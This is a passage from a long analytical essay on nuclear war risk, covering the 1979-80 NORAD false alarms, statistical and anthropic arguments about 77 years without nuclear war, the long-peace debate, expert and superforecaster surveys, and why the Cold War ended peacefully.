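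Hart and Goldwater's report contains evidence for both theories. NORAD had been checking its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's officers could not see the problem because they had no display of what was being sent. Perrow's theory would predict something like this. It would also predict the second alarm three days later, which NORAD set off by running the system again to find the fault, and for which bomber crews again started their engines. But NORAD did learn, at least after alarms that had reached the newspapers. It had sent up its fighters in November but did not in June. After the second June alarm, engineers changed the message format and added the missing display, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with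 the sensors before alerting crews.

### The reply from many barriers

Defenders of the system say that Sagan and Pelopidas misinterpret near misses. If an organisation puts several barriers between an error and a disaster, and each barrier stops most of the errors that reach it, most errors will be stopped early, a few will get further, and very rarely one will get through them all. On this view, a good design should produce a long list of near misses without a disaster. Hart and Goldwater made this argument about the 1980 alarms, and denied that the country had been in any way close to unleashing nuclear war.

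Their figures support it. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have threatened North America. Four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the president. One of the four, on 3 October 1979, was a false report of a missile launched off Oregon, caused by a radar picking up a piece of rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the incident woke William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, who wondered how he would have used the last four or five minutes.

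This is a good answer for peacetime false alarms, but it assumes that the barriers fail independently. In a crisis they may all weaken at once, because tired officers already expect an attack, aircraft are already loaded, and leaders have less time. Sagan points out that a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or with high political tension. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has applied reactor-safety methods to deterrence, adds that crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or does not, so it is hard to say when one barrier has failed and the next has begun to matter.

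Some weapons also had very few barriers. The submarine B-59 had no second set of sensors, no conference call and no dependable radio link to Moscow. Governments sometimes weakened barriers too. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, thought this weakened the rule of first confirming that the attack was real. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker order a strike by the remaining missiles if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were going off. Both measures helped deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but they left less chance to catch a mistake.

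Much also depends on the leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list both accidents and leaders' self-control as sources of risk in a nuclear crisis. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, adds that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes in which institutions do little to check their overconfidence. Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more cautious as the Cuban crisis went on. Their caution deserves to count as skill, although it was not a safeguard designed into the system.

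The known incidents are also a poor sample. Miles's work suggests that at least one case on the usual list was less dangerous than people thought. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, warns that governments keep many incidents secret, so the true number of close calls is presumably higher than the public one. The submariners, for example, kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years.

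Judging by the available evidence, American officers handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 competently, and deterrence best explains why neither superpower deliberately attacked the other. The case for luck is strongest for the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders wanted to avoid war but neither controlled, or even knew about, everything their forces were doing.

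## What does the absence of nuclear war tell us about the risk?

We can also judge the danger by counting the years without nuclear war instead of examining individual incidents. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since the Soviet test of 1949 gave the United States a nuclear rival. That record rules out some high levels of danger, though fewer than one might expect.

### What 77 quiet years rule out

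Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and that the years are independent of each other. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war is 0.99^77, or about 46 per cent. The chance falls to about 21 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, and to about 2 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Getting this far would therefore have taken some luck at a yearly risk of 2 per cent and a great deal at 5 per cent.

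Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is r, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − r)⁷⁷, which falls below 5 per cent when r exceeds about 3.8 per cent. This is a weak limit, because a yearly risk of 3.8 per cent would make war within the next century about 98 per cent likely. The record therefore excludes only risks so high that civilisation could hardly expect to last another hundred years.

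The limit also doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below 3.8 per cent. To calculate that chance, one has to start with an opinion about the risk and use Bayes's theorem to adjust it. For example, someone might start by thinking that the yearly risk is 0.2, 1 or 3 per cent, each equally likely.

| Yearly risk | Starting weight | Chance of 77 quiet years | New weight | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
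|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33% | 86% | 61% | 18% |
| 1% | 33% | 46% | 33% | 63% |
| 3% | 33% | 10% | 7% | 95% |

Each new weight is the starting weight multiplied by the chance of 77 quiet years under that hypothesis, then divided by the total of the three products so that the weights add up to one (apart from rounding). The quiet years shift weight towards the lowest-risk hypothesis because it made them most likely. Multiplying each new weight by the chance of war in the last column gives 11, 21 and 6 per cent, so the forecast chance of war in the next century is 38 per cent.

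Before taking the record into account, this person would have put the chance of nuclear war over a century at 59 per cent. The 77 years without one have lowered that estimate, but it is still more than one in three if the rates stay constant. Most of the remaining chance comes from the 1 per cent hypothesis, whose probability the record has hardly changed.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting opinion. If the three hypotheses are yearly risks of 0.05, 0.2 and 1 per cent, the forecast falls to 22 per cent. If belief is spread evenly over every yearly risk from zero to 100 per cent, it rises to 56 per cent. Nothing in the record shows which starting opinion is right.

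### If the risk has changed

The assumption that the risk is constant is also hard to defend. There were two nuclear powers in 1949 and there are nine now, and their missiles, warning systems and disputes have all changed.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war has varied, the record mainly limits the total risk over the whole period and shows very little about how it was spread. Suppose the yearly risk was 3 per cent from the first Soviet test until the end of 1962, roughly 14 years, and 0.3 per cent for the next 63 years. The chance of surviving all 77 years is then 54 per cent. A steady risk of 0.8 per cent gives the same chance, so survival is not evidence for one history over the other. But the two histories lead to very different forecasts. The chance of war in the next century is 55 per cent if the steady 0.8 per cent continues, 26 per cent if the 0.3 per cent continues, and 95 per cent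 if the early 3 per cent returns.

Someone who thinks the world has recently changed should give the older years less weight, which leaves little evidence. If only the last ten years resemble the future, the same 5 per cent test rules out only yearly risks above 26 per cent.

The risk is probably also concentrated in short crises. Theodore Sorensen, an aide to John F. Kennedy, recalled that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, those two weeks carried as much danger as 40 to 69 years with a 1 per cent annual risk of war. The average yearly risk would then be a poor guide to any one year, and the chance of another such crisis would matter more than the number of quiet years.

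### What near misses add

Near misses seem to help with the shortage of data, since there have been many more of them than nuclear wars, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some think that so many close calls show the risk was high. Others reply that if none of them led to war, they cannot have been very close.

Both sides have a point, because the yearly risk depends on how often dangerous incidents happen and on how likely each one is to end in war. The 2014 Chatham House review lists thirteen near misses, about one for every six years since 1949. For simplicity, we can treat them as equally dangerous. If each had had an even chance of causing war, the chance of surviving all thirteen would have been about one in 8,000, so a typical near miss was almost certainly much less dangerous than that. If each had a one-in-ten chance of causing war, the chance of surviving them all would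 have been 25 per cent. At one in a hundred, it would have been 88 per cent. The thirteen escapes therefore favour the lower figure by only about three and a half to one, although the yearly risk is ten times greater at the higher figure (1.7 per cent against 0.17 per cent).

To estimate the risk better, we would need to know what else could have kept each incident from leading to war. A false alarm that one officer dismissed was much less dangerous if three other people would have dismissed it too. We would also need to know how many smaller incidents ended at an earlier stage, since these show how well the first barriers work.

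Hart and Goldwater's count of American warning conferences allows a rough estimate of how strong the barriers between a false alarm and a launch were. Over eighteen months, the first stage let through four of 147 signals, or about one in 37. If the second stage was equally good, a false alarm would reach a president about once every 14 years, and the president would still have to believe it and order a launch. This supports the view that the barriers were strong, but only for peacetime alarms on the American side. There is no comparable count for the Soviet Union.

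News of a near miss should also affect people differently, depending on how common they thought near misses were. Hearing about B-59 should have worried anyone who believed that no submarine captain had ever called for his nuclear torpedo, but someone who had assumed that such things happened every few months could reasonably have been relieved to hear of only one.

### Would anyone be here to count a failure?

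A more basic objection is that people can only look back on a history they survived. If a catastrophe would have killed everyone, every observer will find a past without one, however dangerous the world was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that this selection effect hides.

In the simplest model by Ćirković and colleagues, P is the probability that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, happened in some period of the past, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. If humanity still exists, the probability that the catastrophe is in its past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this is one in eleven, so the true probability is 5.5 times the one survivors would infer from their past. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they concluded that we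 should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the one-in-eleven figure but says it describes how often people who already know P should expect to find an eruption in their past. A scientist instead knows how often eruptions happened and wants to estimate P. Long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare, but given that survival, the number of eruptions she finds suggests a true rate somewhat higher than the observed one. These two effects cancel out. Thomas thinks that believers in the anthropic shadow have considered only the second.

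He supports this with a thought experiment. Jill is a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She estimates the rate of volcanic eruptions from Earth's geological record in the ordinary way. Jack lives on Earth and has the same record. He knows only one thing that she doesn't, that he is Jack, and this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. An earlier online post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded, more tentatively, that the simple estimate from past frequency was probably fine.

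Thomas's argument looks right, although he admits one step is controversial. Some philosophers think the number of people who would exist under each hypothesis is evidence, and on that view even Jill's reasoning needs a correction.

The dispute matters much less for nuclear war, because people would probably have survived to record it. A war in 1962 or 1983 might have killed hundreds of millions directly and many more through famine, but historians would very likely have survived in Argentina or New Zealand. If the chance that someone would survive is 95 per cent and P is one half, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an error of under 3 per cent. One could instead weight each possible world by its population, since a randomly chosen person is less likely to live in a depleted one. Even then, if a war halved the population, the true risk would be less than twice the apparent risk.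 Ćirković and colleagues focused mainly on natural disasters, and wrote that the statistics of the distant past are generally little help with man-made ones. The 77 years are therefore genuine evidence, and their main weakness is that there are so few of them.

### Is the long peace a trend or a lucky run?

There is more data on wars in general than on nuclear wars. In 1986 John Lewis Gaddis called the period since 1945 the "long peace", and in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it was part of a much broader decline in violence. Their critics ask whether the years since 1945 are unusual enough to need an explanation.

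Pinker's case looks strongest when war deaths are measured in proportion to population. National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike* reports that war deaths per 100,000 people fell from 70 in nineteenth-century France to 60 in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.3 today. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist who became one of Pinker's main critics, objected that almost anything divided by population will seem to decline, because population has grown so fast. But a person's own risk of dying in a war does depend on population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examined that risk from 1816 to 2007 and found that wars had not become more severe despite population growth.

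The best-known test uses absolute numbers. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, to test whether the process that produces wars had changed in 200 years. He explained the method further in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which covers 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003.

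Clauset built on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who studied the statistics of war in the 1940s. In Richardson's model, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which most events are small and a few are enormous. Clauset notes that if people's heights followed a power law with the same average as now, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. In data like these, a long time can pass before an extreme value appears and changes the averages.

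Clauset found that the model fitted well. A new war began on average every 1.91 years. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

- From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars, one every 6.2 years.
- From 1914 to 1939 there were ten of these, one every 2.7 years.
- From 1940 to 2003 there were five, one every 12.8 years.

He then kept the dates of the wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. Because the sizes came from one unchanging pool, any quiet period in these simulated histories arose by chance. About 62 per cent of them contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so one would expect a run like the long peace at some point in such a history. On the same assumptions, a war as deadly as the Second World War would happen about once every 161 years.

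The 62 per cent is the chance of a quiet stretch somewhere in the 181 years, but people who believe in the long peace have a reason to look specifically at the years after 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. If large wars had come at their overall average rate, 64 years chosen in advance would have contained about 8.5 of them, and a rough calculation puts the chance of five or fewer at 15 per cent. That is much more suggestive of a long peace than the 62 per cent, though it still falls short of the usual standard for rejecting chance.

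The data also contain too few large wars to reveal a moderate change. Clauset says that a real change could have happened if it was not dramatic, and he estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. His test covers wars everywhere, including those in which no great power fought another, and he suggests that more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have offset less war in Europe. A constant world total could therefore hide a real peace among the great powers, which was Gaddis's subject.

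Wars between great powers are rarer still. Braumoeller counted about two wars a century that engulfed the whole international system, or a risk of 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of going from 1945 to 2026 without one is 19 per cent. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he said that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without such a war before anyone could be confident that the rate had changed. The arithmetic is the same as for nuclear war, since at 2 per cent a year the chance of having no such war falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years.

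Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) found no long-term decline in war under any of the several definitions it considered. He did find that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if states go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13 per cent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle, at least 70 million people. He attributes this risk to leaders' dislike of losing, which leads them to keep taking steps that seem reasonable but can end in a catastrophe nobody intended.

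In a review of Braumoeller's book, the economist Michael Spagat accepts that states have not become steadily less likely to start conflicts but finds the argument about the size of wars weak. Braumoeller tested whether the power laws before and after the Second World War had different slopes, could not show that they did, and then treated the two distributions as identical. With so few large wars, failing to find a difference is poor evidence that there is none. Spagat also objects that Braumoeller extended his curve to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data. He adds that Pinker had claimed only a jagged and reversible decline, mostly since 1945.

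Other researchers have found a change by searching for one directly. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a method that detects when the statistical behaviour of a series shifts, adapted for data with a few enormous values. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. It is also doubtful that wars begin at a constant rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 followed a power law too, meaning that conflicts cluster, with long quiet periods between the clusters.

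Together, these tests have not ruled out luck as an explanation of the long peace, though they fall well short of showing that luck explains it. The evidence for a change around 1950 is respectable, but nuclear deterrence, American alliances and exhaustion after two world wars fit that date about equally well, so the tests cannot show which of them to credit.

### What forecasters think

Because the historical record is such limited evidence about the risk, researchers have also asked people to estimate it. The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) compared estimates from skilled forecasters and nuclear experts, partly because the extent of their disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty.

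In the largest survey of experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words to explain their answers. The table compares their median forecasts with those from earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected, all converted into a constant yearly risk.

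| Year | Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 110 experts | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | the same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | at least 10% fewer people in the world by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | the same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | more deaths than in the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
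| 2005 | 79 security experts | a nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |

The 2015 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues also give that survey's result as 6.8 per cent by 2030, or 0.45 per cent a year. The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament on catastrophic risks, which had 169 participants according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

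The yearly figures fall from more than 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but they cover different events, so the fall does not show that people have become less worried. A single nuclear attack, perhaps by terrorists, is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The 2005 group put the probability of an attack by 2015 at 20 per cent, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against their estimate.

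The 2024 participants also expected the risk to vary with events. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. Summits between adversaries made no difference to the median forecast. The experts thought six policies together could halve the risk, and preferred a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. A later article based on the survey, which a Harvard seminar discussed in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports that they considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first less important.

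These are careful but fallible opinions. Most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to an event that has never happened.

The experts' estimate is five times the superforecasters', and the historical record is almost no help in choosing between them. At the experts' 0.25 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without such a war would have been 82 per cent. At the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent, it would have been 96 per cent. The record alone would favour the lower estimate by ten to one only after about 1,100 years without such a war.

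## Why did the Cold War end peacefully?

The risk of nuclear war probably fell further between 1985 and 1991 than in any other six years of the nuclear age. In that time the Soviet Union gave up its control of eastern Europe, destroyed some of its newest missiles and then broke up. Great powers have seldom lost so much without a war, and Soviet leaders had several chances to fight for what they were losing.

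### Six years of decisions

On 10 March 1985, Konstantin Chernenko became the third elderly Soviet leader to die in 28 months. When the Politburo met the next day, Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 and was now foreign minister, proposed Mikhail Gorbachev, and everyone else agreed. Krechetnikov (2005), of BBC Monitoring, calls the choice obvious because most of the others were too old, though he also describes a backroom deal that eased it. The party had passed over Gorbachev for Chernenko only a year earlier. Gorbachev recalled in *March 11, 1985* that the dying Yuri Andropov had recommended him in December 1983, though Gorbachev didn't know it at the time. If Chernenko had been healthier, he might have kept the job until the late 1980s.

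In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik and discussed scrapping all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield based partly in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on it to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. An agreement might have failed anyway. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, told the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the following February that Congress would never have ratified one.

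Until February 1987 Moscow had insisted on a single deal covering medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to negotiate on each separately, and the Politburo agreed the next day. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, to include shorter-range missiles as well, among them the new Oka, whose range the Soviets considered too short to be covered. In December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

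In 1989 Gorbachev had to decide whether to keep communist governments in power abroad. Soviet troops had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. On 4 June 1989 Polish voters rejected their communist rulers in a partly free election. The same day, Chinese troops were killing protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, which showed that a communist government could still respond with violence. Gorbachev let Poland appoint a non-communist prime minister. In October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the police held back. The more than 300,000 Soviet troops in the country stayed in their barracks, both then and when the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Romania's was the only Eastern European revolution that year in which many people died.

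German unification was harder for Moscow to accept, because the united country would be in NATO. The Soviet Union still had legal rights in Germany as an occupying power, and Gorbachev could have used them to obstruct unification. In mid-1990 he conceded that a united Germany could choose its own alliance. In return Germany limited its armed forces to 370,000, renounced nuclear weapons again, agreed to keep foreign troops out of the former East Germany and paid billions of marks towards the Soviet withdrawal.

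On 18 August 1991 senior officials, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They cut him off from the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch, while Yazov had his own. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, defied them from the parliament building. KGB special forces balked at storming it, three young men died in the streets, and on 21 August Yazov ordered the troops out. The failed coup destroyed what remained of central authority. Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved a week later, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

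The Cold War did not end entirely peacefully. Soviet forces killed well over a hundred civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius between 1989 and 1991, but Gorbachev never ordered a general campaign to hold the Soviet Union together by force.

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors since Gromyko's reply to Baruch. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) finally provided for inspections on Soviet territory.

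| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT, 1972 and 1979 | growth in the number of missile launchers | its own satellites and sensors |
| INF, 1987 | land-based missiles of 500 to 5,500 km, all banned | a full inventory, inspectors at the listed sites, and a permanent watch at one missile plant in each country |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | regular exchanges of data, about a dozen kinds of inspection, and shared radio data from missile tests |

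The INF Treaty's inventory was as important as its inspections. Joerg Menzel explains in a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management that a memorandum attached to the treaty described every site, facility and system the treaty covered. Each government could therefore check the other's detailed declaration on the ground and from space. The United States also needed an agreement with the five allies that had hosted its missiles, so that Soviet inspectors could visit the bases.

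The complete ban made cheating easier to recognise. If a treaty allows a hundred missiles, an inspector who sees one has learned very little, but under the INF Treaty a single hidden missile was a violation. The 1946 plan was meant to provide the same advantage for uranium plants. START I allowed thousands of weapons, so it needed more elaborate checks, such as looking under a missile's nose cone to confirm that it carried no more warheads than declared.

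Neither treaty provided for tracking the warheads after they were removed from the missiles. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall a Reagan administration official telling the Senate that verifying the destruction of INF warheads would be too intrusive.

In March 1987, American officials asked for inspections at "any time and place" and were surprised when the Soviets accepted. The National Security Archive's documents show that Soviet negotiators were willing to go further than the Americans. The American government then retreated, because its intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors in their own secret plants. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

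Gorbachev wanted large cuts, and he could not get them through the US Senate without inspections. The treaty would also remove American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so the Soviet military supported it despite disliking the loss of the Oka missile. Inspection had probably become less dangerous since 1946, because satellites had already found most of the likely targets and the Soviet Union had enough missiles on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike. But most of this had been true for a decade under Leonid Brezhnev, who still refused inspections. The Soviet Union accepted them in 1987 largely because its leadership's goals had changed.

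### Why the Soviet Union retreated

Alan Dobson and Steve Marsh write that the two most common explanations for the end of the Cold War are a carefully planned American victory and the internal decay of the Soviet system. They call the two "seriously incompatible".

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make the strongest case for economic decline as the explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share, and the cost of subsidising eastern Europe was rising. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States nearly 8.7 million. Western companies were also sharing research across borders in the industries that mattered most for modern weapons, such as microelectronics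 and aerospace, and the Soviet Union was shut out. Brooks and Wohlforth think these pressures explain why Moscow opened up to the West instead of isolating itself and spending more, as it had in the past.

The best evidence that the Soviet Union could no longer sustain the confrontation comes from men who hated the result and had good reason to claim that Gorbachev had thrown away a strong position. Yazov, one of the 1991 plotters, later said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose all the NATO countries and had to look for a way out. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, told colleagues during the START talks, "We need START like we need bread and water." Akhromeev, who hanged himself after the coup failed, had written that the country could no longer afford military confrontation.

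English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that this account neglects the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. He argued that the old guard had an alternative, and cited a plan that General Makhmut Gareev and his superior had favoured under Brezhnev. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that the plan included a smaller army, fewer troops in eastern Europe and fewer commitments in poor countries, so it was itself a retreat. They also said they had claimed only that retreat was the most likely response to decline, not that it was inevitable.

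Soviet decline seems to explain the retreat in general, but it explains the arms agreements less well. Brooks and Wohlforth date Gorbachev's radical turn to about 1988, after his economic reforms had failed. But he had already stopped nuclear tests in August 1985, dropped his demand that arms issues be settled as a package in February 1987, and offered thorough inspections that April, when his five-year plan still provided for higher military spending. Fear of a more expensive arms race, which he described to the Politburo in October 1986, explains part of this. Decline also does not explain why the retreat was peaceful, since Austria-Hungary was in decline in 1914 and went to war.

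The case for crediting Gorbachev himself is strongest in explaining why the end was peaceful. An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs calls him the most important precipitating cause of the end of the Cold War. Another member of the 1985 Politburo might easily have tried to save money on weapons, but would have been much less likely to let the East German government fall. This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Gorbachev did not want the outcome he got. He meant to reform communism, and Brooks and Wohlforth think he would happily have kept eastern Europe if its citizens had not organised against their rulers. Second, restraint began before him. In 1980 and 1981 Brezhnev's Politburo privately ruled out invading Poland because it thought the Soviet Union could not bear the consequences.

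Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, adds a less familiar group, the scientists and peace activists who worked across the East-West divide. He used Russian archives and interviews to argue that they sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses. Von Hippel and his co-authors, who took part, give several examples:

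- Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies of how to respond to SDI. They advised against building a Soviet version and recommended much cheaper countermeasures.
- In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, of an American environmental group, proposed seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov got permission over a weekend, and by July American seismologists were setting up instruments in Kazakhstan.
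- In 1987 Velikhov arranged for members of Congress to visit a large radar in Siberia that Washington said violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it did, and the government began to dismantle it.
- In July 1989 a Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked up radiation from a nuclear warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea from 70 metres away. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones on ships without intrusive inspection.

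The Kazakhstan stations put foreigners with instruments near one of the most secret places in the Soviet Union more than a year before the INF Treaty. But the scientists' influence depended on who was in power. East-West scientific meetings had taken place since the 1950s with much less effect. Velikhov had become an adviser to Gorbachev after travelling to Britain with him in December 1984, and few Soviet scientists had ever had such access. The scientific contacts probably affected what Gorbachev offered and how quickly more than whether he wanted to offer anything.

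Reagan's military build-up and SDI put real pressure on the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev worried about another round of the arms race. Reagan's admirers go further and claim that this pressure forced the Soviet Union to give in, which Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's book, dismisses as "conservative mythology". When the pressure was most intense, in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks, and Gorbachev's first plan later raised military spending. Yakovlev's memorandum on untying the package is especially hard to reconcile with the admirers' theory because he did not base his case on SDI. He argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a bold offer could produce an agreement before the president left office.

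The case for Reagan's engagement is stronger. He had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in 1981, which most people took for propaganda, and he accepted the idea when Gorbachev offered it. He also overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. A president who had treated Gorbachev's concessions as a trick could have stopped the process in 1987.

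Nuclear deterrence also helped by making the Soviet Union less dependent on eastern Europe for its security. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people after the German invasion of 1941, and it had held eastern Europe partly as a buffer against another invasion. With tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, it could give up the buffer without much fear of attack. Brooks and Wohlforth say that nuclear weapons made retreat easier for Soviet leaders to accept but did not cause it. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when it invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, so deterrence cannot explain why it acted differently in 1989.

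Soviet decline probably made some kind of retreat likely under any leader, and nuclear deterrence made retreating fairly safe. Gorbachev deserves more of the credit for how early the arms concessions came and how little force he used.

### Thousands of warheads in four countries

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were left in several countries, under guards whose pay was losing its value. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *With Courage and Persistence* ranks Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers at that point, based on the weapons on their territory. Moscow still held the launch codes, though Ukraine could perhaps have built its own controls eventually.

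Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had foreseen the danger. Their bill to fund the securing and dismantling of Soviet weapons became law about two weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed, according to NTI (2012), a non-profit group that Nunn later co-founded. The programme began with $400 million from the Pentagon's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* describes its growth to more than $1 billion a year across three departments. The money paid for safer transport and storage, for cutting up missiles and submarines, and for civilian work for weapons scientists. The programme also covered chemical and biological weapons, including what remained of a large secret Soviet biological programme.

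The shorter-range weapons were back in Russia by May 1992. That month Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to join START I and to enter the NPT as non-nuclear states. Belarus and Kazakhstan carried out the agreement with little argument, and in 1994 American teams flew more than half a ton of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan. Ukraine's parliament hesitated because it wanted protection from Russia and compensation for the uranium in the warheads. Under a deal of January 1994, Russia supplied reactor fuel in exchange for the warheads, and the United States provided money. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. Russia broke its promise in 2014, when it seized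 Crimea, and again with the full invasion of 2022.

At a workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a senior Soviet weapons official that the Soviet Union dilute the weapons-grade uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal used up much of this uranium, 500 tons from about 20,000 warheads, according to von Hippel and his co-authors. For twenty years the deal supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, and it earned Russia some $17 billion.

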